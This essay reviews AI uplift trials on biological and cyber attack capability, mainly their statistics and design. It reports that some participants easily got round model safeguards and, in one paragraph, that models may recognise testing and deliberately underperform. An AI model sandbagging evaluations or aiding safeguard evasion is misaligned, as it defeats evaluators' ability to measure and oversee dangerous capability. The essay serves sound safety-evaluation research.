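The statistical power a trial needs depends on which mistake is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they recommend 95 per cent power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. Their example is a fivefold improvement, which would need only about 50 people per arm if the control group succeeded at the same rate as in the Active Site trial. But a trial designed around that target would have a good chance of missing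 a doubling.

*Principles and Guidelines* puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. It recommends that new claims about AI be tested at the 0.5 per cent level instead of the usual 5 per cent. With 80 per cent power, detecting a doubling would then require about 540 people per arm instead of 320. This caution suits a claim that AI makes office workers more productive. Vaccaro's priorities seem better for a trial meant to catch a dangerous model before release, because a false alarm can lead to a second trial, while a missed danger may not be discovered until somebody exploits it.

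A trial that finds no significant difference has not shown that a model is safe. To show that, the organisers need an equivalence test, in which they state in advance the largest uplift they would tolerate, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. The interval in the example above, from 0.8 to 2.3, could not rule out a doubling. Reflection's report mentions a small sample and a significant outlier, but still says that "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". A small sample with an outlier leaves the result uncertain in both directions, so it can't support that conclusion.

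*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which followed a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, concludes that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It recommends a detailed description of how AI changes what people do, partly on the grounds that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. A trial of ten people can provide such a description and show where a model helps. But a developer deciding whether to release a model does face a yes-or-no decision, and a description of ten people gives it little idea of how large the effect is.

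### Learning more from few successes

A trial that counts partial progress can detect a difference with fewer participants, because more people reach a milestone than complete a task. To succeed at cell culture in the Active Site trial, participants had to transfer their cells to fresh containers three times, with at least 70 per cent alive after the first transfer and at least 85 per cent after the other two. The milestone was a single transfer with more than 70 per cent alive. If 30 per cent of the control arm reached that milestone and the model doubled the rate, 40 people per arm would be enough.

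The drawback is that people can reach a milestone without being able to cause the feared harm. A model might help them begin an experiment but not get past the stage where most of them fail. Hong and colleagues also recorded the furthest step each person reached, and used a statistical method called ordinal regression to estimate how much more likely the AI arm was to get further. This uses more of the data, but their regression assumes that AI has the same proportional effect on the odds at every step, so the single estimate wouldn't show whether AI helped only at the start.

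Another way to gain information is to analyse the tasks together. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible effects, called a prior, and revises it using the data. In a pooled model, the results from each task also inform the estimates for the others. If only a handful of people produce a virus but many grow cells, the cell results help to narrow the estimate for the virus. The result is a credible interval, which has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true effect if the model's assumptions are right.

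One assumption of the pooled model is that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on another. If AI helps people grow cells but misleads them about DNA, the average effect describes neither task. Hong and colleagues also chose their pooled model only after seeing how few people had finished. They compared several versions and reported that the pooled estimates broadly agreed, which is reassuring, but an analysis chosen after seeing the data is weaker evidence than one registered beforehand. A future trial could avoid this by registering the pooled model as its main analysis.

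### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through good prompts, extra tools, trained users and the removal of refusals. An uplift trial measures the model together with its users' skill at eliciting help from it, so a trial with unskilled users understates what a practised person could do with the same model. The METR essay notes that 40 per cent of the AI arm in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model explain the failure.

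The clearest evidence of this comes from the Scale AI trial, in which Zhang and colleagues gave the same questions to novices with AI and to models working alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices with access to several leading models scored 25 per cent. On a broader set of laboratory questions, the scores were 61 and 42 per cent. Many participants would have done better by copying the best model's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the novices did better, scoring 28 per cent against the best model's 21 per cent.

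Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend a third arm in which the model does the task alone. If it outperforms the people using it, they haven't drawn out its full ability. This works for desk-based trials, but a chatbot can't do physical lab work, so laboratory trials have no equally simple check. Their organisers can instead train participants for longer, recruit people who already use AI every day, or give the model better tools.

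More practice may not help. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The METR essay leaves open whether such trials understate or overstate the effect of AI in the real world. Even so, as one of Paskov's interviewees put it, a trial shows how well people use a model now, but the safety question is often how well they will use it a few years after its release. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them once users have improved.

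The model may also perform below its ability, which training the participants would not correct. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that recent models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, and may then underperform. Anthropic's experts judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and the paper suggests that this could reflect such behaviour rather than a real loss of ability.

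## Trials in which people wrote plans or answered questions

Most published uplift trials are desk-based because such trials need no laboratory and can finish within days or weeks. RAND and OpenAI published the first two in January 2024, and neither trial found a statistically significant effect. By 2026, people with models were scoring far higher than people without them. The models had improved, but the trials had also changed.

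### Two trials without a significant result

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial in which RAND asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers and plan a biological attack. Each of the four scenarios had a different kind of attacker. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model; the two teams used different models. RAND did not name the models, which dated from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone who knew language models, so most teams were not novices.

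Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored alone, then met for two days to discuss their disagreements before settling on final scores. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. This gives a plan with uneven scores a lower result than an ordinary average would. For example, scores of 9 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5 but a geometric mean of 3.

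Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams with only the internet averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 64 out of 100 trials. No plan scored in the scale's satisfactory range.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what these models could help with. Twelve plans are too few to support that conclusion. The published scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of having a model that runs from about 1.25 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the data are consistent with a moderate benefit too. A single unusual team could also shift the result. In the fourth scenario, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise and scored lowest of the four internet-only teams. Without that scenario, the teams with a model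 would have scored almost 0.6 points below the internet-only teams, instead of 0.22.

Refusals weakened the test further. One model refused so many detailed questions, especially about biology, that its users went back to search engines. The other refused less, but its users lost time checking its answers and getting around its safeguards. The scores loosely fit this account, since teams with the first model matched or beat the internet-only teams on the operational side in all four scenarios but did worse on the biology in three.

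RAND also ran three extra teams, all with a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they wrote the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. The third team, made up of people skilled at getting round safeguards, wrote the best. Judging by the chat logs and interviews, though, its biology score came mainly from careful reading of scientific papers. The experts also didn't discuss its plan at their meeting, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average, so its narrow lead over the next plan (5.24 against 5.11) probably means little.

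Mouton and colleagues inferred that who was on a team mattered more than whether the team had a model. This is useful for designing trials, because large differences between teams will hide a small difference between the arms unless there are many teams.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) avoided some of these problems. OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks around different biological agents so that nobody could join the answers into a single plan.

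Participants worked in supervised sessions of up to five hours and spent roughly 20 to 30 minutes on each task. An outside expert then marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which arm they came from, and a second expert confirmed the marks. The results for the two main measures were:

| Group | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
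| Students | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

Accuracy measured whether an answer included the key steps, and completeness measured whether it included the details needed to carry them out. GPT-4 did not save participants any time. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" and said that none of the differences was statistically significant.

The table shows a larger gain for experts than for students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI gave the experts a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, and gave the students the ordinary version. By one automated count, about 10 per cent of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1 per cent of the experts'. The experts' larger gain could come from their own training, from fewer refusals or from both.

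Part of the gain in completeness scores may come from a difference in note-taking, as OpenAI pointed out. Language models write long answers, whereas people searching the web don't always write down every detail they find.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticised how OpenAI marked accuracy. A participant who missed an early step got no marks for later steps, so someone who made a single early mistake could score about the same as someone who had found nothing. OpenAI reasoned that a real attempt would fail at the same point. The rule is sensible for estimating danger, but it discards information about which steps the model helps with.

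### The dispute over OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI compared the arms on five measures for each of five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. With that many, a few will probably look significant by chance. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.1 per cent.

The correction reduces false positives but makes real effects harder to detect. At the stricter threshold, a trial needs about two and a half times as many participants to keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. OpenAI's trial had only 25 people in each arm of each group.

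Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, objected that the trial had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate, and that a single question needs no correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its report that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without adjusting for the other comparisons.

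The reply to Marcus is that OpenAI measured dozens of outcomes, and corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to guard against picking out one of them, such as total accuracy, after seeing the results. OpenAI's report does not name a primary outcome, so an outsider can't tell whether total accuracy was always the main question or only seems so in hindsight. Registering a primary outcome beforehand would have largely settled the dispute.

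I lean towards Marcus on this point, if only because accuracy is such a natural thing to measure first.

 

Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He notes that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If the AI arm happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task. He also points out that on one task 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, against 1 of the 25 without it. That is a risk ratio of 4, but it is based on only five people. If the model had no effect, the AI arm would still have a lead at least that large about one time in six.

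OpenAI conceded that missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, and that standard significance tests mainly guard against false alarms. It had kept the trial small partly because every such trial teaches more people about biological threats.

A version of GPT-4 without refusals probably gave experts a modest advantage on written tasks, but the trial was too small to establish this firmly. RAND's result does little to contradict this, because its confidence interval extended to a benefit of 0.8 points on a 9-point scale, close to the 0.88 points that OpenAI's experts gained on a slightly longer scale.

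### Trials behind Anthropic's safety decisions

From 2025, Anthropic used uplift trials to help decide how strictly to protect its models. It said that it needed to know more than a model's quiz scores, and that the fair comparison was with the internet, the most easily available alternative.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Sepal AI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Removing the safeguards avoided the refusals that had hampered RAND's teams, and using an outside grader gave Anthropic less room to influence the scores.

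Anthropic reported that people with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and wrote plans with far fewer critical failures. AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues such claims, reproduces the passage. Zhang and colleagues write that the uplift contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards.

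They also criticise the trial for its tiny groups and for testing one model at a time, since a real attacker could combine several. The group size is the more serious problem. With nine people per group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the true difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of most research on people. With 25 per group, as in OpenAI's trial, the figure is about 0.8. Very small trials can easily miss more modest effects, and when they do find an effect, they tend to overestimate its size.

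Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reached a similar view of developers' evaluations in general. It argues that these evaluations reveal only a limited amount but show that AI-enabled biological risks are plausible, and that Anthropic was therefore largely justified in activating the stricter safeguards.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 in a trial with experts, just under Anthropic's threshold of 2. A small trial can't show which side of the threshold a model with that score is on. Suppose each arm has ten people, the average scores are 59 and 30 per cent, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The ratio of the averages is 1.97, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.8.

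A ratio of average scores also differs from a risk ratio. If one arm averages 59 per cent and the other 30, the model has clearly improved the plans, but perhaps nobody in either arm has written one that would work.

Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card (the developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests), gives the main results. In the virology trial, participants with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. None of them produced a complete protocol. In the scenario trial, the graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

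A different secondary account reports average scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. If those figures are right, the ratio is about 1.7, lower than the 1.97 for the weaker Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview didn't necessarily help less, because the ratio depends heavily on the control arm's score. Scores can't rise above 1, so a control average of 0.37 limits the ratio to 2.7 however good the model is.

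Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It may have held back during testing, its users may have been less skilled, or the difference may be due to chance. The groups were too small to tell which explanation is right.

By June 2026 Anthropic had become more worried. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It places the model below the threshold for help with novel weapons, but says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models.

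*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, warns that time-intensive tests with subjective expert grading may become impractical or outdated as models improve faster. It calls for new automated tests of the hardest steps towards a weapon. These would be quicker, but they have no control arm, so they can't replace the comparison with the internet that Anthropic wanted.

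### Novices who outscored experts

Scale AI and SecureBio's trial, published in February 2026, produced the clearest effect so far. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 biology novices in two groups. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology or film, worked through about 200 test questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. They did longer coding tasks, usually one each, and each person stayed in one arm.

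Participants in the AI arm could use several models side by side, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants had at least an hour and a half for each question and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

The main odds ratio is 4.16, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. If the control arm's true success rate was 5 per cent, this corresponds to a risk ratio of about 3.5, with an interval from roughly 2.4 to 5.3. Even the lower end is a large effect. The AI arm also did better than the control arm on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

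On one test, of practical virology problems, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with models. On another, about handling human pathogens, they scored 10.4 and 41.3 per cent. The scores without models were low partly because many questions had several correct answers and participants had to find all of them.

The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. Experts got 22.2 per cent on the virology problems and 31.0 per cent on the pathogen questions. They did better on molecular biology, with 32.5 per cent against 25.3 per cent for the novices with models.

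This comparison favors the novices. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the same tests. The result shows that a novice with a model and three to six times as long can outscore an expert, not that a model turns a novice into an expert. The result is still worrying because attackers are rarely short of time.

In another respect, the trial probably understates what the models offer, because they often scored higher alone than when novices used them. The AI arm's scores also rose over the hours on most tests, while the control arm's barely changed. If this pattern holds generally, a trial that allows only half an hour per task, as OpenAI's did in practice, will miss some of the uplift.

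The trial has several weaknesses:

- Ten people answered nearly all the written questions. The results therefore say more about the questions than about novices in general, and some participants had previous experience of testing or prompting language models.
- Those ten alternated between the arms in a fixed order, not a random one. This is probably a small problem, because each person served as their own comparison.
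- On the longest virology task, the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions, which affected three of the ten marking criteria for one section. This was the one set of tasks on which the AI arm did not do better (53 per cent against 58).
- A few participants found questions from two of the public tests online. The organisers stopped using one test early and asked people not to look at the answers to the other.

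Zhang and colleagues' most quoted finding about safeguards is that 89.6 per cent of participants with models had little difficulty getting past them, but this was poorly measured. An AI system searched participants' written comments for signs of difficulty, so a person who never mentioned the subject counted as having had none. The same system recorded refusals by a model for 22 per cent of participants in the control arm, who had no model to use. The true share who got past the safeguards easily may well be high even so.

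Participants were also far too confident. When people in the AI arm said they were 100 per cent confident, they were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent in the control arm. A confident mistake that loses one mark on a test could waste weeks of work in a real attempt, and the would-be attacker might never find out which step was wrong. Test scores are therefore an uncertain guide to how far someone would get in practice.

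### Help with cyberattacks

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an early uplift trial on cyberattacks, which Meta ran with 62 of its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each person first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3. Neither the experts nor the novices got significantly further with the model.

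Every participant did the first challenge without the model and the second with it, which makes the result hard to interpret. Practice on the first challenge could make the model look more helpful than it was, and tiredness could do the opposite. A slightly harder second challenge would also hide uplift. Meta could have avoided these problems by giving half the participants the model first and varying the order of the two challenges.

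The same paper describes a trial on planning chemical and biological attacks, in which pairs of people worked for six hours. It found no significant uplift either.

Cyberattacks are in some ways easier to study than biological ones. Participants can attack a practice network that behaves much like a real one, and the computer records how far they get, so the trial needs no harmless substitutes or panel of graders. But a model can also carry out many of these tasks itself. Anthropic tests its recent models' cyber abilities on tasks such as writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. How much a model improves a novice's performance matters less once the model can do most of an attack alone.

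### Better models or better trials?

Earlier trials had null results, and later ones found large effects. The models improved over that time, but the trials also differed in almost every other respect, so better models may not be the only reason for the change.

| Trial | Models | Refusals | Participants | Time allowed | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Two unnamed models from 2023 | Yes | 12 teams of three | Up to 80 hours each | 0.22 points lower out of 9, not significant |
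| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | For students only, in the main | 50 experts and 50 students | Up to 5 hours | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 4 models | Removed | Groups of 8 to 10 | Up to 2 days | Much higher scores, far fewer critical failures |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Several models from 2025 | Some | 57 novices | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Accuracy up from about 5 to 17 per cent |

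RAND's teams wrote complete plans, where one bad section could ruin the score, while Zhang's novices mostly answered separate questions with known answers. Models are good at such questions, so this format would probably have shown more uplift even in 2023. Zhang's trial also used about 200 questions, which gave it a much better chance of detecting a difference than RAND had with 12 plans. The null results of 2024 were not strong evidence of no effect, so the real change since then may be smaller than it appears.

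There is some evidence that the models themselves matter. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people with Opus 4 did better than people with the other Claude 4 model on the same task. In the 2026 virology protocol trial, Mythos Preview's users had fewer critical failures than users of either older model. But Opus 4.6 doesn't fit the trend, and none of these trials included a model from 2023.

A cleaner test would randomly assign similar people to an old model, a new model or no model, and give them all the same task and the same amount of time. Because the method would be constant, the difference between the two AI arms would show how much the models had improved. The old model's weights would still need to be available, and both models would need their refusals removed.

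Opinion at RAND has shifted without such a trial. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. This claim is much stronger than the desk-based trials support. None of RAND's teams in 2023 wrote a satisfactory plan, and none of Anthropic's participants in 2026 wrote a complete virology protocol, though their scores had risen.

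Desk-based trials also leave out the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the Scale AI trial with Active Site's laboratory trial and concludes that the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It notes that neither trial covered a novice who designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. That novice's performance at a desk would matter much more than their laboratory skills.

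## Trials in which people did laboratory work

Someone who can write a good plan for growing a virus may still be unable to grow one. Laboratory trials therefore give novices a bench, equipment and a goal, then check what they produce. These trials are slow and much rarer than desk-based ones. Researchers have published only two in any detail: a pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Active Site's trial with 153. Both used models that are now more than a year old.

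### Ten novices at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, ran its pilot to find out whether researchers could measure "real uplift". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* uses the term to mean an improvement in what an untrained person can do at the bench, as opposed to what they can describe on paper. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. The task took three days, and each person could try twice.

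On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without. On the second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without did so. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without.

The AI arm's lead of one person is very weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. Five of the ten people had confirmed successes, and because five is an odd number, one arm had to be ahead. If ChatGPT made no difference, that would be the AI arm half the time. Even the first-attempt lead of three to one would arise by chance about one time in four. A trial this small can detect an effect only if the model turns almost certain failure into almost certain success, with a result such as four successes against none.

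The organisers also helped people who got stuck, for example with wording a prompt, because they wanted everyone to attempt as much of the task as possible. Control participants therefore had expert help that a lone novice wouldn't have. The organisers thought this was part of the reason the task proved too easy for them. For future trials they suggest adding obstacles such as mislabelled samples, which people without AI might find hard to diagnose. These obstacles would make uplift easier to detect, but a trial built around problems that AI is good at solving would also exaggerate it.

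The pilot was more informative about how people used the model, and it revealed problems that would not affect a model's benchmark score. In preparatory sessions, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and voice. They found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to solve this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

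### Studies by the British government and AI developers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, runs its own laboratory studies but has published little about them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes research into how using AI models affects people's success at laboratory tasks, and says AISI hopes to release more results later. In *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the news site Transformer quotes the main finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an ...". (Wet lab means physical laboratory work, and an LLM is a large language model.) This is weak evidence of uplift without a success rate for people who had only the internet, because some of them might have succeeded too.

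The institute's most quoted figure comes from a desk-based task. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.8 to 7.9). Separately, the institute tested selected AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check that its scoring was realistic.

Transformer's article did not separate these two pieces of work, so it gives the impression that novices succeeded in a laboratory. Transformer also wrote that AI made people "almost five times more likely" to produce a feasible protocol, which confuses odds with probability. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54 per cent, which is 2.7 times as high.

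Developers have published even less laboratory work with novices. Hong and colleagues, who ran the Active Site trial, cite a 2025 study by Anthropic alongside the Los Alamos pilot and the British work, and describe such studies as rare and very small, short or both. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a procedure for copying DNA 79 times more efficient. This result shows what a model can contribute to research, but not whether a beginner does better with the model than without it.

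### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran its trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 77 people in the AI arm and 76 in the control arm. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects and about a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, but few had done much practical biology.

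Participants had five tasks. The warm-up was pipetting (measuring tiny amounts of liquid accurately). The three "core" tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and virus production. The fifth was measuring an amount of RNA. The primary outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks, since someone who failed any of them could not make a virus from scratch.

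Participants received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked.

The trial reasonably approximates a beginner working alone in a well-equipped laboratory, but few attackers would have such a laboratory. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up the laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues accept that success in the trial would therefore not show that a person could carry out the whole process independently.

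Participants in the AI arm used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the essay published by METR. If scores on such questions reliably predicted how much a model helps with laboratory work, the AI arm should have had a large advantage.

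The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, helped to fund the trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board, and Active Site consulted them about the design, but neither had authority over it. Developers might well prefer a finding of no uplift, so it matters that Active Site registered the main outcome beforehand and kept the assessors from knowing which arm a sample came from.

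### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results for separate tasks, which Active Site also gives in a plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, were mostly better for the AI arm:

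| Task | Success with AI | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The cell culture results are the best evidence that AI helped. The success rate was 68.8 per cent with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, with a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled the p-value.

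Among people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished everything early, the gap was wider (79.7 against 62.5 per cent) and the p-value fell to 0.025. Excluding dropouts can distort a comparison, but the distortion here is probably small because the numbers excluded were almost equal (13 with AI and 12 without).

A more serious reservation is that the trial tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. Hong and colleagues argue that a correction would be too strict because each task involves a different skill. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would lower the significance threshold to 1.25 per cent, and neither cell culture result would meet it. But people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts, so AI probably did help with cell culture.

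The AI arm's lead in virus production is harder to interpret. Participants could attempt this task only after succeeding at cell culture, which more people in the AI arm did. Of those who succeeded, about 26 per cent in the AI arm and 21 per cent in the control arm went on to produce the virus, so much of the apparent advantage may come from the earlier task. Participants also chose how to divide their time, so a good result on one task could come at the expense of another.

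The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks, and behind only at the last step of cloning. That count overstates the AI arm's advantage because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a few extra people who get started will raise the AI arm's figures at several steps. In a statistical model of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

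Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the main outcome happens to have the same upper limit.) On this analysis, there is about an 85 per cent chance that AI raises the success rate at all, and AI is unlikely to multiply it by more than 2.6 on average.

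### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect"

The trial's main result does not establish whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. Four successes against five would be unsurprising if AI made no difference, and not very surprising if AI doubled the success rate. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 includes both possibilities, and also the possibility that AI cuts the success rate by three quarters.

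So few people completed the core tasks that two more successes in the AI arm would have reversed the direction of the result. Six people would have succeeded in that arm against five in the other, and the risk ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79. Active Site makes the same point and says a larger sample would be needed to estimate the effect precisely.

Four of the 77 novices with access to AI completed the core tasks. The true success rate for people like these, with these models and this much time, is therefore probably between about 2 and 13 per cent. If AI had enabled a third of novices to complete the tasks, the group would almost certainly have had far more than four successes.

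In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Steph Batalis, a biochemist at CSET, suggests asking of any AI safety evaluation what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. She argues that a valid result may not support the broader claim people want to make from it. Active Site measured whether beginners, most of them students, could complete three separate tasks within eight weeks using models from mid-2025. Its result supports the claim that those models didn't make most beginners competent. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, people with a year to spare, or later models.

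### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 forecasters before the results were in. Thirty were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virology experts. They predicted what share of each arm would complete all three core tasks:

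| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain, but the order stayed the same in most of the checks that Parry and colleagues ran.

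The virologists' forecasts of how many novices would succeed were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done such work for years forget how hard it was to learn. But their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by only about 1.33, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. The superforecasters predicted the success rates much more accurately but expected AI to double them.

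The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would finish with AI. Their overall forecast was 27 per cent and the superforecasters' was 16 per cent, both well above the trial's plausible range of about 2 to 13 per cent. They may or may not have been wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances, because the ratio between the overall forecasts with and without AI, about 2.3, is inside the trial's interval for the risk ratio.

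Learning the result changed the forecasters' view of the danger only slightly. In the first survey, before they knew the result, the median forecaster gave a 0.3 per cent chance that in 2028 humans would cause a disease outbreak, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and the median was 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six had lowered their estimate, 30 had kept it the same and nine had raised it.

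Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how a different result would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 per cent. So the forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. That seems reasonable, since an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and a way to avoid being caught, and the outbreak risk includes laboratory accidents.

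### The reanalysis of the cloning task

Molecular cloning was the only task on which the AI arm did worse, and it kept most participants from completing the core sequence. They first had to work out which pieces of DNA to join and by what method, which they could do at a computer. Then they had to join the pieces at the bench.

According to the original data, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. Most people seemed to have identified the right materials and then failed at the lab work, which would suggest that AI can tell people what to do without giving them the practical skill to do it.

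In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that this account was wrong (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Many people whom the trial had counted as choosing correctly had asked for several pieces of DNA that included the right ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people had used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four had used the right combination with the wrong method, which leaves 29 people who could have succeeded.

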